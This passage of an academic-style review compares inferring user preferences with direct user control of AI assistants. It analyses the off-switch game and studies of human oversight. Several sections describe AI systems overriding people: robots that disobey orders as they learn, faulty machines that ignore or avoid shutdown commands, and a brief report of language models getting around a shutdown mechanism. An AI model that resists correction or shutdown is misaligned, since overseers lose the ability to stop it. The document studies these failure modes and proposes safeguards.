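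Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help a machine work out what Dora wants. The theory that she wants to do exactly what she does requires only a description of her behaviour. A realistic theory also has to separate her goals from her inattention, so it is likely to be longer. Its mirror image, in which she wants the opposite, is about as long as the realistic theory. This part of the argument is less rigorous because the length of a description depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the realistic theory was very short, but that would move the missing assumption into the language.

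The machine therefore needs an assumption about human error that it cannot get from observation alone. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss the most common one, *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability that a person picks option c proportional to

exp(β E[U(c)])

where U is the option's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0.02 per euro, a traveller who would gain 70 euros from the direct flight chooses it about 80 per cent of the time. The percentages in the first Lisbon example were an assumption of the same sort.

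Random mistakes tend to average out over many trips, but Dora's do not. With the percentages in that example, each cheap ticket she buys makes θ = 5 four times as likely relative to θ = 30. After five such purchases, an assistant that started with even odds would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong value, and would expect almost no benefit from asking her.

Tan and colleagues would replace this assumption with *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. The assistant would then treat a ticket Dora bought after half an hour of comparison as better evidence of what she wants than one she bought in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that turning such ideas into a usable account of how people plan will be extremely difficult. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that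 humans share assumptions a machine could use.

Telling the machine what to do does not entirely avoid the problem, because what people say is also behaviour. Clara would type "as cheaply as possible", and so would Dora if she forgot about the hours. But an interface that only carries out their choices doesn't need to work out which of them is making a mistake. Dora's mistake stays visible on the screen, where she might notice it. If she doesn't, she will lose 70 euros on every trip, and the software won't help her.

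### Building a house with an assistant that has to guess

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, tested inference on a much larger problem than paperclips and staples. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players gain a point for each block that brings the building closer to the goal and lose one for each wrong block.

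An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm did badly. Most of the blocks it placed at first were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated predicting from acting by training a neural network to predict which type of block the finished house would have at each position and what the person would do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves before it makes one.

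With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. The researchers also trained an assistant to imitate a human expert, a method that resembles an early stage in training chatbots. It built about 3 per cent of the house and saved the player four actions.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a study. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert who could not see the goal, in varying order. Participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the new one 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others like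 them.

The experiment is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions quickly enough to be useful. The comparison with imitation is less impressive, since the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of an expert. The study didn't include an assistant that players could instruct. Players saw a transparent blueprint of the house on their screens, and if they could have shared it, the assistant would have had nothing to infer. People outside an experiment often have no blueprint, which is a reason to want inference. But they may also change their minds as they build, and the study didn't test this because the researchers fixed every goal in advance.

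Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human player. Two simulated a player who pursues goals almost optimally. These models built about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real players built 25 per cent. They predicted real players' actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players.

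A wrong assumption about human error can therefore make an assistant less useful even when the task is harmless. The researchers had assigned each player's goal, which let them build better models without solving the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An assistant watching Dora buy tickets has not been given her goal, so it would have to solve that problem.

### Asking a question first

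Each of the hundreds of blocks a Minecraft player places is a clue to what the player wants to build. A chatbot user may type only a sentence, so the assistant often has more to gain from asking what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on ratings of single replies discourages such questions.

They suggest training on whole conversations instead. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. A question at the start would then be worth asking if it prevented a wasted attempt later. For a programming assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would then gain from looking for bugs, even ones the user hadn't noticed.

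This is a proposal, and they tested nothing like it. Like the building game, it would need a realistic model of the user. If the simulated user answered every question, the assistant might learn to ask far more questions than real people would tolerate. If she always knew what she wanted, the assistant would get no practice with people who are unsure.

### Partners that people can steer

The building study measured how much an assistant helped. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, asked whether people also value control for its own sake. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The researchers trained an AI chef with settings that a player can adjust to make it more or less likely to do particular jobs.

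In the first experiment, 59 people played with this chef and with a conventionally trained one, without seeing any settings. Teams with the adjustable chef scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. People seemed to prefer the partner whose team delivered more soup.

The second experiment, with 116 people, separated control from performance. Everyone played with three versions of the same chef. One let the player choose its settings before each round, one displayed random settings that the player could not change, and one had hidden random settings. Players then chose a partner for a final round, and they picked the controllable chef most often.

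Their ratings help explain why. At equal scores, players found the chef with visible, fixed settings more predictable than the one with hidden settings, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. When they could choose the settings, they also rated the chef higher on effectiveness and enjoyment. Choosing the settings raised those two ratings about as much as delivering one more dish did. Players gave lower ratings to a chef that didn't seem to follow its settings, and their ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment dropped more when they had chosen the settings themselves.

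In three kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have led to equal or higher scores. McDonald and Gonzalez think this suggests that people will give up some performance for a predictable partner. But players had only three practice rounds with the controllable chef in each kitchen, so they may not have worked out which settings were best.

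Shneiderman could reasonably cite these results, since people preferred to direct the machine even when doing so didn't raise their score. But the hidden chef's settings were random, so it wasn't inferring what its partner wanted. The experiment compares control with no control, and the Minecraft study compares good inference with poor inference or no help. Neither tests whether people would rather instruct an assistant or work with one that guesses well.

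### Are preferences the right target?

The discussion so far has assumed that people have preferences and that the difficulty is getting them into the machine. Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach, which includes the view that a machine serves a person well by satisfying her preferences as far as it can.

They argue that a preference is only a ranking and leaves out the reasons for it. A traveller who takes the train to Lisbon instead of flying may be afraid of flying, worried about the climate, or keen to see the countryside. Her ranking is the same in each case, but a night train wouldn't suit her if she wanted to see the countryside. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that, with a model containing only preferences, it is hard to distinguish someone who has changed her mind for good reasons from someone whose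 tastes have merely shifted.

Some values may not have an exchange rate either. Tan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equal, and an extra hundred euros on one side would hardly settle her choice. Using a single number θ to convert hours into euros assumes that people always either prefer one option or value both equally. That assumption is reasonable for choosing most flights but not for deciding where to live.

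They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate. If a traveller wants a fake review to pressure a hotel into a refund, an assistant that only matched her preferences would write it, but a good assistant should refuse. *Position* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but objects to negotiating the standards, because people with harmful values could get those values approved. It proposes starting with a non-negotiable minimum standard, though someone would still have to decide what that minimum was.

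Russell has a good reply to much of this. He defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, so a future in which someone keeps a promise can rank above an otherwise identical one in which she breaks it. He also counts speech as behaviour, so a machine can learn a traveller's reasons from what she says and use them to predict whether she would like the night train. The hotel owner's preferences count too, so Russell's machine would have a reason to refuse to write the fake review. He could also ask what makes a negotiated standard good if people would not, on reflection, prefer to live under it.

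But preferences this broad are harder to infer. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she likes apples more, or perhaps she wanted exactly that sequence. If her preferences can depend on whole histories, both explanations fit, and the machine needs further assumptions to choose between them.

Russell's reply is weaker when a person has not yet formed a preference. A machine that is uncertain about θ treats θ as an existing fact to discover. But someone torn between freedom and security may not yet prefer either, and the wording of the machine's question could push her towards one. Displaying the options, as Shneiderman recommends, gives her more room to work out what she thinks, although the order in which they appear can also influence her.

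### Which tasks suit inference

Tan and colleagues accept that machines can learn reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For these tasks, the harm from a wrong guess matters most. Suppose an agent like Letizia suggests a web page. The user saves ten minutes if she wants the page and loses five seconds if she doesn't, so the suggestion is worth making even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that she wants it. Now suppose an assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for 180 euros without asking. A correct guess also saves her ten minutes, worth 5 euros if she values an hour at 30, but a wrong one wastes the whole fare. The assistant would have to be more than 97 per cent sure that she wants the ticket for the purchase to be worthwhile.

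Building a Minecraft house is closer to the web page, because a player can remove a wrong block in one action and the assistant can learn from the removal. The case for inference is strongest for tasks like this, with many small steps and visible results. The same assistant would be much harder to justify if its mistakes did serious damage or took weeks to appear.

When people can easily say what they want, they should usually say it. Kasbah's owner needed to give only two prices and a deadline. An agent that tried to work out her lowest price from her past sales would have taken longer and might have sold the album too cheaply. Telling is also safer in a cockpit, where the crew must know what the automation will do before an emergency. However, the evidence Shneiderman mentioned for this concerned trained operators, not the public.

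Many purchases fall in between. An assistant can use what it knows about a traveller to choose five flights to show her, then let her pick one and pay. Designers call interfaces *mixed-initiative* when either the person or the machine can take the next step. In 1997, Maes similarly proposed adding an agent to Shneiderman's film display that would highlight films the user might like and leave the rest on the screen.

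The evidence is thinner for tasks with higher stakes. Raees and colleagues found that recent research on active interaction with AI mostly covers low-risk areas such as education, leisure and sport, and neglects healthcare and security. The onion soup and Minecraft examples are also low-risk. A patient choosing between two treatments might have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. If she has never made such a choice, a machine has no similar choices of hers to learn from, and she may not be ready to tell it what she wants.

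## Does uncertainty make a machine accept correction?

An assistant that guesses what people want will sometimes guess wrong, and Russell's programme relies on people being able to stop it when it does. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure of a person's preferences loses nothing by letting her decide, provided that she never decides wrongly and that asking her takes no time or effort. In practice, people make mistakes, and answering the machine takes time they need for other things.

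### A person who makes mistakes

Rob, the assistant in that game, is considering an expensive hotel that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to Alice. On average, booking it immediately is worth 10, and asking Alice first is worth 18 if she always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and that each question takes time and attention worth c to her. The calculation that follows is an illustration, not a published result.

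There is a 60 per cent chance that the hotel would be good for her, by 30 on average, and she then approves with probability 1 − ε. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would be bad for her, by 20 on average, and she then approves by mistake with probability ε. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε − c = 18 − 26ε − c

Rob does better by asking only if this exceeds 10, so ε must be below (8 − c)/26. If asking is free, Alice can be wrong up to about 31 per cent of the time before Rob stops deferring to her. If each question costs her 4, the limit drops to about 15 per cent. If it costs her 8 or more, Rob has no reason to ask, even if Alice is never wrong.

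The 8 in this formula is the average harm Rob would do by booking without asking. When Rob is more confident, this number is smaller and Rob tolerates fewer mistakes from Alice. If Rob's prior runs from −10 to +90, the number is only half a point, and Neth calculates that Rob stops deferring once Alice's error rate passes about 1.2 per cent.

If she makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time and refuses the booking, Rob would still estimate about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. A good hotel gains her 45 on average and a bad one loses her only 5, so Rob expects to do better by booking anyway. Listening to her answer does no harm, but Rob gains nothing by letting it decide. Neth concludes that wanting information from a person is different from leaving a decision to her, although the two coincide when she never makes mistakes.

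A constant error rate may be too harsh an assumption, because people probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of human error, in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. In this model, if Alice is wrong 27 per cent of the time when 20 points are at stake, she is wrong only 5 per cent of the time when 60 are. Averaged over Rob's original prior, she is wrong 24 per cent of the time, and asking her is worth 13.7 points. If she were wrong at that same rate whatever the stakes, asking would be worth 11.7. People may instead make more mistakes on the largest decisions, which are often the least familiar, and Rob would then have less reason to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and mistakes and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

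Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But the same reasoning would lead a car to ignore an adult if it wrongly rated the adult's judgment as no better than a toddler's.

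Uncertainty is still useful despite these results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a machine will stay under the supervision of a fallible person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her preferences. A standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do this. Modelling uncertainty is not sufficient, though, because the more confident Rob was uncertain too, and an error rate of 2 per cent was enough to stop it deferring.

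### A machine that has finished learning

A machine that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as their attempt to persuade Russell's center that its approach won't work.

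Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer one time in ten and asking her is free. Leaving the booking to her is then worth 15.4. If Rob could work out from her diary and past trips exactly what the hotel is worth to her, and then decide by itself, the result would be worth 18. Once Rob knows what the hotel is worth to her, it has no reason to ask. While it is still uncertain, it may also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish learning if it is off.

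*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) describes a model with the same decline. In each round a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. It learns about her preferences from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. In their simulations, with ten actions to choose from and ten features that might matter to the person, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It produced better results for her than a robot that always obeyed, and in the long run its advantage was greatest with the people who made the most mistakes.

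Defenders of Russell's account can reply that the person loses nothing by this. A robot serves her well if it has learned what she wants and disregards an order only when the order would harm her by her own standards. If it gives some probability to her true preferences from the start and reasons correctly, its eventual confidence will usually be justified.

I find most of the reply convincing, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the learning has gone wrong.

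A machine that has learned incorrectly may still be as confident as if it had learned correctly, in which case it will treat a person's attempt to stop it as another human error.

If designers made her preferences impossible to learn, Rob would stay uncertain but would have no more reason to defer to her than to the lightning in the earlier example. Rob has reason to defer only if her behaviour gives information about her preferences, and that information also lets Rob finish learning them.

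In practice, a machine may have more to learn for a long time, because people change and new situations come up. The objection is therefore strongest for familiar decisions, where the machine has a lot of evidence. How worrying this is depends on whether the machine drew the right conclusions from that evidence.

### A machine with the wrong model

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine's readiness to overrule people is a strength or a flaw of Russell's approach. It cites Milli and colleagues for the first view and Ryan Carey for the second. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake.

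In his simplest game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, but the machine considers both values equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. The person's orders can't change its choice, because it treats them only as evidence about θ.

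In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases averages 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person can gain from all the others. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no more reason to follow that command than any other.

Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 to her on average, but it works only if the machine can't avoid situations where she could give the command. A faulty machine will take another route if it can. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the command leaves it slightly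 worse off, but fails if avoiding the command brings even a small benefit.

The theorems fail here because they assume that the machine's probabilities for θ are correct given the evidence. Carey's faulty machine gives zero probability to its own formula being wrong. A defender could add that possibility to the machine's prior, but Carey replies that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer could do the calculations. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He thinks such a design is feasible within the CIRL framework, so his criticism is of relying on uncertainty alone.

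Milli and colleagues examine a more ordinary error, in which the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose Alice dislikes noise, but Rob's model of her doesn't include noise. When she turns down a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub, Rob can't explain her choice and attributes it to carelessness. In the researchers' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did well. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

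They also propose a way for a robot to detect the problem. A robot that uses the preferences that best explain the orders it has seen, without a prior, will follow a first order whenever some possible preferences would make that order the best one. The proposed robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. However, the simulated people made random mistakes of a known kind, and each round was independent of the last.

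Carey's counterexample to this kind of check is a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and then performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine passes the check but never shuts down.

Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to write down the right reward function. Neth concludes more generally that once people can send misleading signals, designers need the right prior instead, which may be just as hard. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice ranges from −40 to +60, but Rob's prior runs from −10 to +90, and Alice errs 5 per cent of the time. Rob calculates that asking is worth 38.5 and booking is worth 40, so it books. Under the true range, asking is worth 16.7 and booking is worth 10. Neth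 also uses Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it would go ahead without asking.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about extreme cases. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. He argues that an urgent request is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and that even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the benefits of finishing a task.

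Suppose a plan is worth 50 if it goes well and −10,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and the machine puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. It expects a gain of about 40, so it starts work. Suppose also that people would demand that it stop in 90 per cent of catastrophic cases and, by mistake, in 2 per cent of harmless ones. If they make that demand, the machine raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. It then expects to lose about 380 by continuing, so it stops. People's mistakes matter much less here than in the hotel example. But if the machine had started with an estimate of one in a billion, the same demand would still leave its estimate below one in ten million, and it would carry on.

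Thorstad's argument therefore needs the machine to have a reasonable prior and to give weight to what people want. He thinks those who expect machines to resist shutdown should have to defend the assumption that a machine would lack one or the other. That is a fair demand to make of an argument that catastrophe is likely, but a proof that the machine is safe has to show that it would have both.

### When each knows something the other does not

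So far Alice has known everything she needed to judge the booking. But a capable machine will often have information that its user lacks, and the reverse may also be true. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Russell, shows that a machine can then have good reason not to wait for a person's decision, even if that person never makes mistakes.

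In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| Her system | Old-version code | New-version code |
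|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her, she must decide without knowing which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. That arrangement is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Old-version code at worst fails harmlessly, and she can infer from a question that the code is new. This arrangement is worth 1.75, more than any other in the game.

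Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant observes nothing relevant beyond what the person's own observations cover, one of the best arrangements is for it always to wait. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, one of the best arrangements is for it never to wait. They prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, as can giving the assistant less information.

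A variation on the file example, in which she can't see which version she has, helps explain why. The best average they can reach is then 0.5, and one way to get it is for the assistant always to wait and for her always to approve. If she finds out her version, they can reach 1.75, but only if the assistant stops asking about old-version code. The assistant therefore defers more when she knows less, even though she then approves everything.

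If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and it could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable and can make the assistant defer less. An interface that showed her the code type would solve the problem in this game, but a machine that has read a million documents can't show her everything.

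The model assumes that the person is rational, that she and the assistant share a payoff, that both know the structure of the game, and that they interact only once. It also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game depend on this last assumption. Under these assumptions, an assistant that acts without asking is doing what is best for the person on average. But she sees only that it didn't ask, so she can't tell whether it had useful private information or a faulty model of what she wants.

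People also have a reason to keep an off switch on a machine that knows their preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it could still choose something disastrous if it lacked a fact that the person had. Rob may know exactly how much Alice likes a hotel but not know that it flooded this morning. *Human Control* (2023) proves a guarantee about shutdown for CIRL machines under several conditions, including that the machine knows what the person has observed and that she never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

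### Other ways of making decisions

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes such a machine's decisions worse on average. Neth argues that designers might have reasons to build machines that decide differently, and that these machines could reject information.

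Many people give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and they may want their machines to do the same. Such a machine can prefer not to receive evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. In an extreme case, Rob would judge each option only by its worst possible result. If Alice sometimes approves hotels that she will hate, the worst result of asking is −40, the same as for booking at once, while doing nothing is worth 0. Rob would therefore switch itself off without asking, which is safe in the hotel game but makes it useless as an assistant.

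Caution of this kind matters only because Alice makes mistakes. If she never did, and Rob carried out her answer, asking her would always lead to the better outcome for her, whether that was booking the hotel or not. Even a very cautious machine could then accept her decision. Neth's objection is therefore most serious when people can make mistakes.

Neth gives another reason for doubt, which applies even to machines designed to follow the standard theory. Exact Bayesian updating is generally too hard to compute, so real machines will approximate it, and a sophisticated machine may recognise that its own reasoning could go wrong. Good's theorem requires the machine to be certain that it will update correctly. If it has any doubt about this, in some situations it would do better to refuse free information. Neth doesn't establish how common those situations are, but he argues that even one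 failure could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible.

Like Tan and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues doubt that people always either prefer one of two options or value both equally. The raters whose choices train language models usually can't say that two answers are impossible to compare, so a rater who can't compare them must still choose, and may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to the machine, even if her judgement is excellent wherever she has a preference.

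This can affect whether the machine defers to her. Suppose Alice can't compare the options in a third of her decisions and picks at random, but makes no mistakes in the rest. A machine that assumes there is always a better option would count about half of her random picks as mistakes and put her error rate at 17 per cent. That is above the 15 per cent limit for the hotel booking when a question costs 4, so the machine would stop asking her. Benavoli and colleagues would let the machine represent that she can't compare some options.

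They also propose to give shutdown instructions absolute priority. If a machine adds up points, with 1,000 for obeying a shutdown command and some number for finishing its task, a task worth 2,000 will outweigh the command. They would rank obedience first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second, so that no amount of success at the task could compensate for evading shutdown. The priority applies only when the person has said "shut down". Otherwise, the machine continues its task.

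This would keep a confident machine under control, which uncertainty alone can't do, but it gives up part of Russell's original idea. The machine would obey because its designers ranked obedience first, whether or not it had learned anything from the command. The car carrying the toddler would stop when the toddler told it to, unless the designers had also specified whose commands count. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of priority would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

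### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad reviews recent experiments in which some language models got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated this behaviour. These results matter to anyone deploying the models, but they don't directly test the off-switch theorem, because developers did not build the models as players of assistance games. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

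A language model therefore doesn't refute the theorem by evading shutdown or confirm it by complying, since it may comply because its developers rewarded that in training. A more direct test could use an assistant that does estimate its user's goal, like the one that helped people build houses in Minecraft. Researchers could give simulated users a stop button, have them press it by mistake at different rates, and see whether the assistant begins to override them at the error rate the theory predicts. They could then remove something that users care about from the assistant's model and run the test again. If Milli and colleagues are right, the altered assistant should override its users too often.

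## Can people keep control through the interface?

Even if a machine accepts correction, someone has to notice when it has gone wrong. Shneiderman's programme relies on this more than Russell's, because it does not change the machine's objective and expects people with clear displays and working controls to catch most mistakes. Psychologists and engineers had studied how people monitor machines for decades before anyone delegated work to a language model. Their findings are mostly discouraging, and newer experiments with AI agents have produced many of the same results.

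### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about factories and aircraft in which automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Engineers had automated the work partly because they considered operators unreliable. But the engineers left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often included emergencies.

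Suppose an operator used to control the temperature of a chemical reactor by hand, and a computer now does it while she watches. On most shifts nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A traditional remedy is to make the operator write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm could monitor the temperature, but then someone would have to notice if the alarm broke, and the operator is unlikely to keep checking one that has worked for years.

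Her skills also fade. An experienced operator brings the reactor to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a few years of watching, she may perform like a beginner again. She also knows less about what the reactor is doing at any moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

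When the alarm sounds, the operator has to take over at once, in unusual conditions that demand more skill. The computer may have compensated for a slow fault until it no longer could, so the first sign comes late. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated systems were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have.

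*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Someone supervising a coding agent has an easier job in some respects. She can usually pause the agent without causing an accident, and its requests for approval give her something to do. But approving a hundred similar requests also dulls attention, and if the agent breaks a program she has never read, she has to learn how it works before she can repair it.

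### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice instead of looking for other evidence. Researchers measure the resulting *overreliance* by giving people a machine's answers to a set of questions and counting how often people accept the wrong ones.

Explaining an AI's answers can help people judge them, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They found that explanations could reduce overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easier to check.

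In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that force people to reflect, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. A company that chose its features by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop those designs.

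An interface can also show how certain a machine's answer is. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises several similar results and reports that stating uncertainty can help people recognise unreliable advice.

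Marking answers as uncertain works only if the machine is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it marks 20 as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones, a user who checks those 20 will catch 8 errors. If it marked 20 at random, she would catch about 2. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to all 100 answers, so it doesn't help her decide which to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that such warnings fail.

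Confident wording has the opposite effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65 per cent of the time. The researchers combined this rate with how often each model was confident but wrong, and estimated that people would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer nearly 10 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested, and 40 per cent of the time with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old. The comparison suggests that people accept fewer errors when a model is more accurate, but not that they get better at spotting the errors that remain.

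### Mistakes that look like finished work

Pattie Maes, who defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997, co-wrote one of the more worrying recent studies of how people supervise them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent to give each participant correct code, code with a defect that made a visible check fail, and code with a defect that passed the checks.

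Participants readily found the defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some saw evidence of a defect but misread it, and many ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. For example, an agent might write code for a shop that offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but make delivery free only above 50. A programmer who tests orders of 20 and 80 euros will see nothing wrong, because the defect only affects orders of exactly 50.

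The researchers had earlier interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another looked closely only when something wasn't working. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Their habits make sense if failures are easy to notice, and Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. But language models' failures are often hard to notice, because their wrong answers can be as fluent and complete as their right ones.

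A better display might expose more of these errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. People using an existing, wordy display had missed small errors with large effects, so the researchers designed a new one. With the new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident in their judgements, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is useful, but the extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less.

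*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more benefit from supervision. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people, such as a website that adds insurance to an order unless the customer removes it. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They became less aware of the tricks, found the work mentally harder and felt less in control. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let the user decide, which is close to what Shneiderman would have recommended.

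### What people approve

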